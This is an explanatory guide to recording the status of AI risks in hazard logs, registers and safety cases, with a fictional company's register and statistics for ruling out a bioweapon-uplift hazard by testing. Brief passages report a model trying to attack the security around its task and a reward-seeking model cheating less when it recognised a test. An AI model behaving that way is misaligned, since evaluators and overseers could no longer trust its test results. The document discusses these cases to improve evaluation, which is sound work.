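# Recording the status of identified AI risks in safety documentation: resolved, mitigated, dismissed or unverified

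## What a risk status says, and which documents carry it

A risk status is the part of a safety record where the writer states whether testing ruled out an identified danger, a measure now controls it, someone decided to set it aside, or nobody has investigated it. In AI development, the danger is a particular way a model could do harm. Engineers in defence, rail and aviation kept such records long before AI developers did. Most readers cannot repeat the tests, so they depend on the status and any evidence behind it.

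### Hazard, risk, safeguard, residual risk

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines, and the assistant can state a wrong dose. This is a hazard, which is a condition or capability that could lead to harm, whether or not it ever has. The risk is the hazard together with how likely and how severe its harm is. For example, the assistant might answer one in every 2,000 dose questions wrongly, with results that range from a headache to a death. A safeguard is any measure meant to reduce a risk, such as a filter that catches dose questions and refers the customer to a pharmacist.

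Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards as implemented, regardless of what was planned in the design document. If the filter recognises dose questions only in English, the risk of the assistant giving wrong doses in Polish is part of the residual risk.

These meanings come from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The general management standard ISO 31000 instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes opportunities as well as harms (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). A company risk register based on that definition can list a late product launch next to a wrong dose. According to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance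 of AI-Based Systems* (2026), authors writing about AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Even "residual risk" is not universal, since the US military dropped its own version of the term, "residual mishap risk", from the edition of its system safety standard presented in NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). It therefore helps to check that two writers were rating the same thing before comparing the statuses in their documents.

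### The documents and their readers

The hazard log is the most thoroughly specified of these documents. It is a running record of one system's hazards, the accidents they could lead to and what the project has done about them. ASEMS's *Hazard Log* (2022), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's online safety guidance, explains how to run one. A single administrator, working for the main contractor or the ministry's own safety manager, adds, edits and closes entries. Others on the project who need the log can read it but not change it, and safety auditors and regulators may inspect it. The log is the basis for deciding whether equipment may go into use. With rare military exceptions, nobody should declare equipment operational until its risks have been formally accepted as "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which means roughly that the cost of reducing them further would grossly outweigh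 the benefit. In the US military, according to NDIA, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, while a high one goes up to the acquisition executive of the service concerned.

A risk register usually has a wider scope and less detail in each row. It covers an organisation or a programme. Risk owners write the rows, and a risk manager compiles them. Executives and boards use it to decide where to direct money and attention. Because they read it quickly, the status is often a single word or a colour, so a careless status does the most damage in a register.

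Incident logs record events. Operators or safety staff write down what went wrong, and their colleagues use the log to decide what to repair and whether to notify anyone outside. Good logs also include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes coverage of near misses among its criteria for judging official AI incident reporting. Public logs can be broader still. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that labels news items as incidents or hazards. One of its items, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), carries a machine-written summary of a company's disclosure about its own models. An entry in such a log does not prove that what it describes has harmed anyone.

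A safety case lays out the argument for treating a system as safe enough for a stated use, along with the evidence behind each step. The team responsible for the system writes it, and a regulator or senior approver reads it to decide whether to approve that use. The UK defence guidance treats the hazard log as the main source for the argument, so a wrong status in the log becomes a false premise in the case. AI developers have partly adopted safety cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, reports that developers' safety frameworks commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of residual risk once safeguards are in place.

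The document outsiders are most likely to see is the system card, which many writers call a model card and which a developer publishes with a new model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these cards as the main way developers disclose a model's capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and safeguards. The developer's staff write the card. Customers, researchers and officials usually read it after the developer has decided to release the model, so they can only decide whether to use the model, restrict it or ask questions. Feakins and colleagues see system cards as a sign that AI developers are well placed to keep hazard logs. That seems right about the content, but a log changes whenever someone learns something, while a card mostly describes the model as it was at release. A card is closer to what the British guidance calls a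 hazard log report, which is a snapshot of the log on a given date. Outside readers cannot see the log behind the card, if there is one.

A risk report, as Anthropic uses the term, covers the whole company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans to publish one every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explains that, unlike a system card, such a report covers safeguards as well as models, includes models that only Anthropic's own staff use, and gives an overall assessment for each of four categories of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for such risks, sets out the procedure. In-house experts draft the report. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, deciding both whether the assessment is adequate and whether the resulting development or deployment plans may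 go ahead. The report then goes to the board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees see it without redactions, and the public gets a redacted version.

A bad rating in such a report does not have to stop the developer from proceeding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic can use the report to signal that it considers the risk from the industry as a whole unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. A British-style hazard log is stricter, since an unfinished entry is supposed to delay the equipment's release.

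### Where the practice comes from

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882A* (1977) already defined risk, hazard and hazard probability separately. According to Feakins and colleagues, the nuclear industry in Britain formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and other industries adopted it later. The Ministry of Defence released its core project safety procedures for operational use in July 2004, according to the revision record in ASEMS's *Project-Oriented Safety Management System Manual* (2007). The hazard log is now the eleventh procedure in that series.

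AI developers began with promises about what they would do. Anthropic released the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Interest in safety cases for AI picked up in 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme. Feakins and colleagues think much was lost when safety cases were adapted from older industries to AI. In those industries, a safety case grows with the system from early design to retirement and draws on the choices engineers make. AI safety cases mostly argue, at release, that the developer looked for problems and found none. The criticism is aimed mainly at research papers and proposals, and developers may do more in private than those papers describe. It still matters for risk statuses, because the strength of "we looked and found nothing" as evidence depends on how hard anyone looked.

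Documents closer to a real risk record followed in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's deployed models might act against human interests on their own, and was published as practice for possible later obligations. It came out with an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic published a second sabotage report, on a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy to require reports on all its deployed models. The first report under that policy is dated February 2026, though it is not necessarily the first such report by any developer. METR (2026) later reviewed one section of it. By August Anthropic had issued another report, which Axios covered in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger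 "Model 2"* (2026).

The law now requires some of this documentation, which was already customary. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the EU's AI Act imposes its own documentation duties. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it is too early to assess in detail what such rules will change.

### Four outcomes, and what a reader may infer from each

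Whatever the document, an entry can end up in one of four broad conditions.

A hazard is resolved when evidence shows that the developer removed it or when testing ruled it out within stated limits. The reader may infer that the hazard is absent from that system under the stated conditions and for the stated period. The status does not apply to next year's model, or to the same model with web access switched on.

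If a risk is marked as mitigated, the hazard is still there, but somebody has confirmed that the safeguards are in place and working, and that they bring the risk down to an accepted level. The reader can rely on that while the safeguards keep running, but should expect the danger to return if they stop. Ziosi and colleagues reserve "mitigation" for measures that lower the likelihood or severity of harm, which excludes transferring a risk or merely accepting it. The same distinction is useful in a log, because an insurance policy or a director's signature may be a good reason to go ahead, but neither makes a wrong dose less likely.

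Dismissed means that someone set the hazard aside by judgement, for a stated reason, without a test that settles it. The reader learns about the reasoning, which is sometimes excellent. For example, an assistant with no access to a payment system cannot steal money through it. But the status is only as good as the reason, and it stops being valid when the reason no longer holds, for instance when someone connects the assistant to the payment system.

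"Unverified" means that nobody has checked the claim, whether the claim is that a hazard is absent or that a safeguard works. The status is not evidence either way, though people tend to read it as an admission of danger or as a formality on the way to "resolved". Developers can still act on an unverified risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show the models crossing a capability threshold. Their tests had left the question open, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution.

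### What "closed" can hide

Back at the pharmacy, the register has a line that reads "Assistant can state a wrong dose: closed". Any of these histories could lie behind it:

- Engineers removed the assistant's ability to answer medicine questions at all, and then confirmed by testing that it no longer does. The hazard is resolved.
- The filter is running, testers confirmed that it works in every language the site offers, and a director accepted the small risk that is left. The hazard is mitigated.
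- A manager reasoned that customers read the leaflet in the box anyway. The hazard is dismissed, on a rather poor reason.
- The team bought the filter, and someone closed the ticket when the invoice arrived. Nobody has tried it, so the safeguard is unverified.

Now a new employee wants to launch the assistant in a second country. Under the first history, she repeats a test. Under the second, she has to extend the filter and check it in another language. Under the third, she should argue with the manager. Under the fourth, she should put the launch on hold, because the assistant may be giving out wrong doses today.

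Real guidance also uses "closed" ambiguously. ASEMS advises projects never to delete a hazard, but to close it and mark it "out of scope" or "not considered credible", with a justification, which is a dismissal in the terms used here. An entry whose safeguards are still unconfirmed stays open. Yet the ministry's fuller procedure also has staff record "formal closures" with evidence and an ALARP justification, which is closer to mitigated. In the consultancy Chambers' glossary entry, *hazard log*, a hazard is closed once someone has verified the recommended risk reduction measures. Someone trained on that glossary could read a British defence log and assume that a tested safeguard controls a closed hazard, when an engineer had instead judged the hazard not credible. The justification next to the entry would correct the mistake, but people who prepare summaries for executives tend to copy the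 status column without the justifications.

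## Choosing the statuses and the fields of an entry

People who summarise a register may copy only its status column, so a developer should choose carefully which words that column may hold and what the rest of the entry has to record. In a fictional example, a company called Fennel is about to release a language model, Fennel 2. The public will use it through a chat app, and businesses will use it through an API, the interface through which their software sends requests to the model. On 2 March 2026, Fennel's safety team opens a register with four hazards and a single column for status.

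| Entry | Hazard | What Fennel does about it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | The model gives a novice detailed help with making a biological weapon | Tests planned | Open |
| H2 | The model answers harmful requests | A classifier, a small program that sorts requests, screens out the harmful ones | Mitigated |
| H3 | Customers abuse the model through high-volume accounts | Staff review those accounts by hand | Mitigated |
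| H4 | A customer builds the model into a medical device | The usage policy bars it | Closed |

The safety team could probably defend each line if asked, but anyone outside the team would have trouble acting on the table, partly because of its wording.

### Status values in four older schemes

Fennel could borrow its statuses from an industry that has kept such records longer. Three British documents and one American one show roughly the range of statuses it could choose from.

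ASEMS, the defence guidance, leaves each project to define its own statuses when it sets up the log. *Project Wide Hazard Record Process* (James, 2016) sets out the rules for the hazard database of Crossrail, the project that built a new railway across London. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Guidance on the Conduct of Hazard Identification* (2010) gives airports and air traffic services a form to fill in for each hazard. The American document is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. The comparison below uses that 2012 text rather than the current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which incorporates a first set of changes.

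| Scheme | Status values | Evidence needed to close | Who may close |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEMS, UK defence | Open; closed as "out of scope" or "not considered credible". Examples of finer values: just opened, awaiting confirmation of safeguards, ALARP | Confirmation that every safeguard is complete, with an ALARP justification; or a justification for setting the hazard aside | The hazard log administrator |
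| James, Crossrail | New; open; duplicated; transferred; resolved for design, installation, energisation, dynamic testing or trial running; closed | Proof that the contractor's own safeguards meet their safety requirements, and that other parties have accepted theirs | Crossrail's system safety manager, at the contractor's request |
| Department of Defense, MIL-STD-882E | A "hazard status" field, with no values listed in the clauses on hazard tracking | No closing test in those clauses; a separate field holds the verification of safeguards | Nobody named for closing; a designated authority accepts the risk |
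| Civil Aviation Authority, UK aviation | For the entry: awaiting further input, awaiting closure and so on. For the action: ongoing, partially complete, complete | Agreement that nobody will take further action | No box on the form |

The British defence scheme keeps an entry open until its safeguards are confirmed, and any argument that the risk is ALARP is provisional until then. ASEMS gives the example of an operating procedure, which staff may not write until long after engineers first spot the hazard. Fennel's manual review of accounts in H3 is the same kind of safeguard, and H3 would still be open under the defence rule.

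At Crossrail, the meaning of "resolved" depended on the project stage, so an outsider could easily misread it. A contractor could ask for "resolved for design" before building anything, once it had identified the safeguards and declared how it would judge the risk acceptable. For "resolved for installation", the safeguards had to be in place. Crossrail's engineers could work with this because the status included the stage. If an AI developer used "resolved for internal testing" and people shortened it to "resolved", a reader might think the hazard was under control for public release.

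Crossrail also let contractors request each "resolved" status and closure, but only Crossrail could set them. A panel settled disputes about closure. The aviation form has boxes for who identified the hazard, who proposed an action and who will carry it out, but none for who agreed to close the entry. Its closing date is the day people agreed to take no further action, which may have been because the hazard was under control or because they could not think of anything else to try.

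The status "closed" is still ambiguous. James says that Crossrail's safety manager could close a record because the hazard had never been valid, because a redesign had made it irrelevant, or because the contractor had shown that the risk was tolerable. A reader had to open the comments or the evidence field to find out which.

### Why entries stay in the register

Since Fennel's usage policy bars medical devices, someone will eventually suggest taking H4 off the list. The defence guidance and Crossrail's procedure both forbid this. Nobody could delete a hazard record from Crossrail's database once it was saved. Even a hazard that two contractors had entered stayed there, with the status "duplicated".

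The main reason is that a project may have to show later what it decided, when and why. ASEMS warns that a hazard log could come up in legal proceedings, and recommends keeping it after the project ends because it may help with similar systems. Suppose Fennel deletes H4, and a year later a salesperson signs a contract with a maker of insulin pumps. The engineer on that contract searches the register for "medical" and finds nothing. She cannot tell whether the company considered the hazard and dismissed it, or never thought of it.

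Overwriting an entry loses the same information and is harder to notice. James tells Crossrail's staff to keep the old text when they add new text, so that the entry shows how the evidence developed. Once Crossrail had agreed that a hazard was resolved for a given stage, the evidence for that stage became read-only. MIL-STD-882E calls for a log of changes to any part of a hazard record during the system's life.

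Keeping everything has drawbacks. Dead entries pile up, although a filter can hide them from people who don't need them. ASEMS also warns that if a team enters badly defined hazards, the need for a clear audit trail makes them very difficult to reorganise later, so the team should agree on a structure before entering any data. With AI, the evidence may itself be dangerous. Transcripts of the tests for H1 could contain the instructions that Fennel hopes its model will not give. The team can keep the entry in the register and put the transcripts in restricted storage, with a reference to their location for authorised reviewers.

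### Why one status field fails

H2 and H3 both have the status "mitigated". For H2, a tester sent the classifier 300 harmful requests in English through the chat app, and it blocked 291 of them. Nobody has tried other languages or the API. For H3, staff are supposed to follow a two-page procedure and look at any account sending more than 50,000 requests a day. Nobody has checked whether they do, or whether a review has ever led Fennel to suspend an account.

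Now suppose Fennel's head of safety has one tester free in the week before release. She should probably assign the tester to H3, because a day of checking could reveal that the company has no working safeguard there. She can't tell this from the status column. Strictly speaking, neither entry should be marked "mitigated", since the safeguard in H2 is only partly verified and the one in H3 is unverified.

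Fennel could simply forbid the word until someone has checked every safeguard. That would help, but the column would still have to answer three different questions:

- Is the hazard there?
- What has somebody with authority decided to do about it?
- How far has anyone checked each safeguard?

The answers come from different people and change at different times. Testers find out whether the model can help a novice make a weapon, a director decides whether to release it anyway, and the engineer who runs the classifier knows whether it was on last night. According to ASEMS, a hazard usually has several safeguards of different types, so nobody below the person with overall authority owns the whole hazard, and each safeguard has its own owner. If all these people write in one field, each edit overwrites the previous answer. For example, if a director accepts the risk in H3, the field changes to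 "accepted" and no longer shows that the manual review is unverified.

Longer statuses that combine several facts, such as "accepted, partly verified", make the list of statuses too long. Suppose an entry records what is known about whether the hazard exists (five options), what was decided about it (four options) and how far each safeguard has been checked (three options). A single status field would need 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 statuses for an entry with one safeguard and 180 for an entry with two. Separate fields can hold the same information, with three fields for the first entry and four for the second.

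The older schemes already separate some of this information. MIL-STD-882E lists hazard status, verification of risk reductions and risk acceptance as distinct data elements. Crossrail gave every safeguard its own line and status, and told staff not to group safeguards together. A safeguard counted as "implemented" only after someone had checked the evidence that it met its safety requirement. The defence guidance requires reports from the log to distinguish safeguards in place from those a project is still considering or planning.

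The aviation form usefully separates the status of the action from the status of the entry, but "complete" can mislead because it means only that somebody carried out the action. The action "install a classifier" is complete on the day the classifier goes live, even if the classifier misses half of what it should catch.

Risk ratings can also confuse planned safeguards with existing ones. Crossrail's "residual" rating counted both existing safeguards and further actions that contractors could still take, and the risk was rated again if someone rejected one of those actions. A low rating could therefore rest partly on work that nobody had done yet. The Department of Defense avoids this by keeping three ratings. The initial risk is the first assessment and stays as a baseline, the target risk is the level the programme manager plans to reach, and an event risk applies to a specified hardware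 and software configuration during a particular event, such as a test or entry into service. Someone deciding whether to start a test needs the event risk, because the target risk describes a system that may not exist yet.

### A record with separate fields

The record below has ten fields. It combines the four schemes and adds some fields for AI models. It is not a standard, and a developer should not cite it as one.

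| Field | What goes in it | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | One condition or capability that could lead to harm | All four schemes |
| Scope and model version | The model release, products and settings that the entry covers | Department of Defense: the hardware designs or software releases to which a hazard applies |
| Standing | Present, removed, ruled out, not ruled out, or unverified | Department of Defense: the "eliminated" level, for removal only |
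| Decision | None yet, reduce further, accepted, or dismissed | Department of Defense: record of risk acceptance; ASEMS: justification for taking no action |
| Safeguards | One line for each, with its owner, whether it is planned, in force or withdrawn, and whether it is unverified, partly verified or verified | James: a separate status for each safeguard |
| Evidence | References to the tests, reviews or reasoning behind the standing, the decision and each safeguard | James: evidence for closure |
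| Author | The person who made the latest change | James: "last modified by" |
| Approver | The person who agreed to the decision | Department of Defense: the acceptance authority |
| Date | When the author made the change and when the approver agreed | Civil Aviation Authority: dates of creation, update and closure |
| Reopening condition | An event or date that makes the status void until someone reviews it | None as a field; ASEMS lists events that call for an update |

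The standing covers only what people know about the hazard itself. A hazard can be resolved in two ways, "removed" or "ruled out", and if it is ruled out, the scope field gives the limits of the tests. "Not ruled out" means that testers looked for the hazard but didn't settle whether it is real. This is separate from "unverified" because an unverified hazard needs a test, while one that testers could not rule out needs a better test, or safeguards chosen on the assumption that it is real.

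H4 shows why a usage policy should not change the standing. Under MIL-STD-882E, an accident counts as "eliminated" only when it cannot occur, and no amount of doctrine, training, warning, caution or protective equipment can move it to that level. Fennel's usage policy is roughly a warning backed by a contract. It may deter most makers of medical devices, and it gives Fennel grounds to cut off one that ignores it, but a customer could still build the device. The hazard in H4 is therefore present, and the policy belongs in the safeguards field.

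If the decision field is set to "dismissed", the entry needs a reason, which some teams choose from a short list of codes. An acceptance needs a named approver, who should be more senior for more serious risks. The three degrees of verification are a simplification, because a safeguard can pass several stages of checking between a claim that it exists and proof that it works in daily use. A safety case that relies on the entry needs further statuses for reviewers' doubts about it. Adding all of this to the basic record would make it hard to fill in.

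Somebody may have marked a safeguard "in force" without checking it, so each safeguard needs its verification state next to it. If the team also scores likelihood and severity, it should label each score as current or as a target.

Once the fields are separate, a rule can set a short summary from them, so nobody has to choose it. An entry is "resolved" if its standing is "removed" or "ruled out". It is "mitigated" if the hazard remains, every safeguard it depends on is in force and verified, and the approver has accepted the risk that is left. It is "dismissed" if the decision is "dismissed". If an approver accepts a risk whose safeguards nobody has fully checked, the summary should read "accepted, safeguards not verified". The page for executives can then show one short phrase per hazard without anybody being able to overstate how well the hazard has been handled.

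With these fields, Fennel's register looks like this on the day it opens:

| Entry | Standing | Decision | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: biological help to novices | Unverified | None yet | None claimed |
| H2: harmful requests | Present | Reduce further | Classifier: in force, partly verified |
| H3: abuse by high-volume accounts | Present | None yet | Manual review: in force, unverified |
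| H4: use in medical devices | Present | None yet | Usage policy: in force, unverified |

Nothing at Fennel has changed since the first version, but both "mitigated" entries are gone, and H4 is no longer closed. H3 in full reads as follows:

- **Hazard:** customers use high-volume accounts to abuse the model, for example to write fraudulent messages in bulk.
- **Scope and model version:** Fennel 2.0, API accounts only.
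- **Standing:** present.
- **Decision:** none yet.
- **Safeguards:** manual review of accounts that send more than 50,000 requests a day. Owner: head of platform operations. In force, unverified.
- **Evidence:** review procedure, version 1. No completed reviews on file.
- **Author:** D. Marsh, safety team.
- **Approver:** none yet.
- **Date:** 2 March 2026.
- **Reopening condition:** a new model release, a change to the 50,000 threshold or a change in the number of reviewers; in any case 1 June 2026.

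The reopening condition is the least familiar field. ASEMS lists when a project should update its log, such as after a change to the design, an incident, or new information about a known hazard. Those rules apply to the log as a whole, so somebody has to notice the change and work out which entries it affects. With a reopening condition in each entry, the person who understands the safeguard works out what would affect it once, while they are still available. Whoever later moves two reviewers to another team can search the register for "reviewers" and find H3.

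### Rules and standards for AI

A developer may also have to follow AI rules with their own vocabulary. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. They recommend that future standards for advanced AI specify in advance the possible outcomes of an evaluation, such as going ahead, strengthening safeguards, stopping development or withholding release. They also want developers to document their evaluations and explain how they handle uncertainty or insufficient evidence. These recommendations fit well with separate fields for the decision and the standing, but they do not include a list of statuses.

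The comparison omits ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, because that standard covers how an organisation runs its processes overall, and risk management is only one part of this. The comparison does not establish whether ISO/IEC 42001, the draft European standards on AI risk management or the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI prescribe status values, so a developer that has to comply with any of them should check the text before adopting its own scheme. If the text requires particular values, the developer can add them as another column and keep the separate fields.

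### Longer entries or a short list

Ten fields are few by the standards of older industries. Crossrail's procedure listed 27 fields for a new hazard, before anyone had recorded a safeguard. The aviation form has 23, and MIL-STD-882E calls for up to 19 data elements. An entry can hold more than ten items, though, because each safeguard needs a description, an owner and two statuses. An entry with five safeguards has nearly thirty.

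Someone has to fill in all of these fields and keep them current. Crossrail made a training video for users of its database and ran half-day sessions for those who needed more. Busy people are also tempted to copy last month's answers when a form is long, and an out-of-date "verified" is worse than a blank. ASEMS warns that if a project also uses the log to record how hazards relate to its safety requirements, and the log is not well structured, the extra material can obscure which hazards the project has found and cleared.

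People will fill in a short list of statuses, and a board can read it in five minutes, but it discards information that readers cannot recover. A reader who sees "mitigated" cannot tell whether someone tested the safeguard or the company only has an invoice for it, whereas anyone with the full record can produce the short list. This is an argument about what readers can infer rather than a measured result. A company could test it by giving some reviewers the short list and others the full record, and seeing which group finds more of the weak safeguards.

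The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps both forms in its guidance on cybersecurity risk. Its *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* describes a risk register that a more comprehensive "risk detail report" may accompany. NIST (2020) supplies separate data templates for the two, and Quinn, Chua and colleagues (2025) have since revised the report the templates belong to, in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management*. Fennel could do the same, with a one-page list for directors that gives a summary phrase for each hazard and links each phrase to the full entry.

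Software can fill in some of the fields. Crossrail's database automatically entered reference numbers, dates and the name of the last editor. Fennel's could also set the standing of every new entry, and the verification state of every new safeguard, to "unverified", so that nothing is taken as verified because someone forgot to fill in a field. An entry can contain little early in a project and grow as the assessment proceeds, as the Civil Aviation Authority expects.

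If Fennel still has to cut fields, it should cut the standing, the decision and the verification state of each safeguard last. A team of five with one model and six hazards might manage for a while with a single column, because everyone remembers the details behind each entry. That stops working when someone leaves or a customer asks to see the register.

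## Recording a hazard as ruled out by testing

Hazard H1 in Fennel's register, that the model gives a novice detailed help with making a biological weapon, is still marked "unverified". The safety team would like to change this to "ruled out" before the release. To justify the change, the entry has to give readers reason to think the test would have found the hazard if it existed.

The work goes roughly in this order:

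1. State the claim that the test should exclude, and the threshold above which the claim counts as true.
2. Name the model version, and the tools and settings it will have during the test.
3. Run the test and count every attempt.
4. Judge whether the test could have found the hazard.
5. Record the result, with its limits and the event or date on which it expires.

### Stating the claim

A tester cannot count "detailed help", and a comparable threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, also has to be turned into a measurement. As the technology site BGR quotes it, a model is "High" in biology if it could give meaningful assistance to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats.

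Fennel's team asks outside biologists to write questions about the points where beginners usually get stuck. An answer is usable if two biologists, marking separately, agree that it would have got a beginner past that point. The test is meant to rule out the claim that Fennel 2.0 gives usable answers to more than 2% of these questions. The head of safety chose 2% because a beginner who gets one usable answer in fifty, and can't tell which one it is, is probably not much better off than before. Another company might reasonably choose a lower figure. The team should write down its figure before the test, because it is tempting afterwards to pick one that the model has passed.

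Tools matter because a model can often do more with them. In one biology test described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company ran its coding model without web browsing so that it could not look up the answers. This is a sensible way to measure what the model knows, but users of the product can turn on internet access, and a low score without browsing would not rule out the model being able to help them when it has that access.

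The count should include the parts of a test that nobody ran. OpenAI ran the same model on 34 of the 40 tasks in CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, and left out the other six because of technical problems. A register should record those six as untested rather than as tasks the model failed.

### Four results

If Fennel asks 300 questions, the result can fall into one of four groups, each with its own status in the register. The percentages in the table are 95% bounds on the model's true success rate.

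| Result | Example, with a threshold of 2% | Standing | What the team needs next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | 15 usable answers: the rate is above about 3% | Present | Safeguards, or a decision not to release |
| Ruled out | No usable answers in a test that could have found them: the rate is below about 1% | Ruled out | A date to look again |
| Not ruled out | 4 usable answers: the rate could be as low as 0.5% or as high as 3%. Or no usable answers in a weak test | Not ruled out | A better test, or safeguards chosen as if the hazard were real |
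| Not tested | No questions asked | Unverified | A test |

A single usable answer in 300 would leave the upper bound at about 1.6%, still under Fennel's threshold. For a hazard this serious, someone should read that answer before anyone marks the entry "ruled out".

### What zero successes can show

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still have a true success rate above zero. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n.

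With p at 5%, the chance of 300 straight failures is about two in ten million, so a tester who sees 300 failures can forget about 5%. With p at 0.1%, the chance is 74%, so 0.1% remains quite possible. The usual convention is to draw the line where the chance of such a run falls to 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

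| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound | Quick estimate, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Fennel's 0 successes in 300 attempts therefore give an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. To lower that bound to one in 10,000, the team would need almost 30,000 attempts without a success.

Readers need the number of tests to work out how high the true rate could be. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described tests of whether its model GPT-6 Astra would attack the security systems around a task instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The text of the announcement doesn't give the number of tests for Astra. Zero attempts in 20 tests would be consistent with a true rate of almost 14%, while zero in 2,000 would be consistent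 with a rate of at most 0.15%.

The bound also applies to a single attempt, and people can try again. At a success rate of 1%, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one usable answer. This may not help a novice much if they can't pick out the right answer among 99 wrong ones, but it is very useful to someone who can check answers easily, for example by running an attack program to see whether it works. OpenAI allows for retries in its hacking exercises by scoring the model on whether it finds a solution within 12 tries.

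### What the bound leaves out

Fennel runs its first test on 9 March. One tester asks the chat app 30 questions, each in ten wordings, and gets no usable answer in 300 attempts. The draft entry reads "Ruled out: success rate below 1%, threshold 2%". A colleague reads the transcripts before the entry goes into the register.

She finds that the model refused 240 of the 300 requests. A refusal shows how the model responds to a plain request, but it is little evidence of what the model could tell someone who words the request more cleverly. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they don't make the model look less capable than it is. On one biology test, GPT-5.2-thinking refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30% of the time, which explained an apparent dip in its score. By OpenAI's rule, Fennel's model would have 240 successes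 in 300. Leaving the refusals out is more generous, but it leaves only 60 real attempts and raises the bound to 4.9%, well above the threshold.

The ten wordings of each question are also not independent tests, since a model that lacks the relevant knowledge will fail all ten. The 300 attempts do put an upper bound on the model's average success rate on these 30 questions. But a claim about beginners' questions in general rests on a sample of 30, which would give an upper bound of 9.5% even if the model had refused nothing.

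Even a large set of questions may differ from the real activity. OpenAI lists such gaps for its three cyber tests. Its capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a prepared machine to find a hidden text, test isolated skills but not the ability to run a whole campaign. CVE-Bench covers only web applications. Cyber Range, a simulated network, has no active defenders and less clutter than a real one. Not all of these gaps weaken the case for ruling out a hazard. The lack of defenders makes Cyber Range easier than a real attack, so a model that fails there would probably also fail against a defended network. But the model could have a skill that none of the tests require.

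A model may also behave differently in a test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase reward. On impossible coding tasks, this version cheated significantly less when Anthropic presented the setup as a test for cheating. Anthropic made the model chase reward on purpose, so the experiment doesn't tell us how common the behaviour is. But extra attempts would not expose it, because three thousand clean runs in a setting that the model can recognise as a test put a bound only on what it does in that setting.

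So the colleague changes the draft to "not ruled out", and the team designs a second test for 23 March. The test uses 300 different questions, drawn at random from a larger pool, and a version of Fennel 2.0 without the refusal training. The model has web search, because API customers can connect it. An outside specialist in getting models to cooperate has up to 12 tries at each question, wording each try like an ordinary request. The team also mixes in answers from working biologists to check that the marking can detect a usable answer, and the markers pass 41% of the biologists' answers.

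OpenAI compares its models with experts in a similar way. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the median score among 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%, and all the models scored lower. On a virology test, all the models beat the median expert score of 22.1%. Someone who had seen only the protocol results might have concluded that the hazard was ruled out.

Fennel's second test also ends with 0 usable answers out of 300, and the bound is again about 1%, but this time the result supports "ruled out". A register that held only "0/300" would not show the difference between the two tests.

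### A trial that found no significant difference

Fennel wants to know whether a beginner would get further in a laboratory, and written questions measure this only indirectly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chat assistants. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

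The researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. Four of 77 people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed them, as did five of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but this doesn't prove that the models didn't help.

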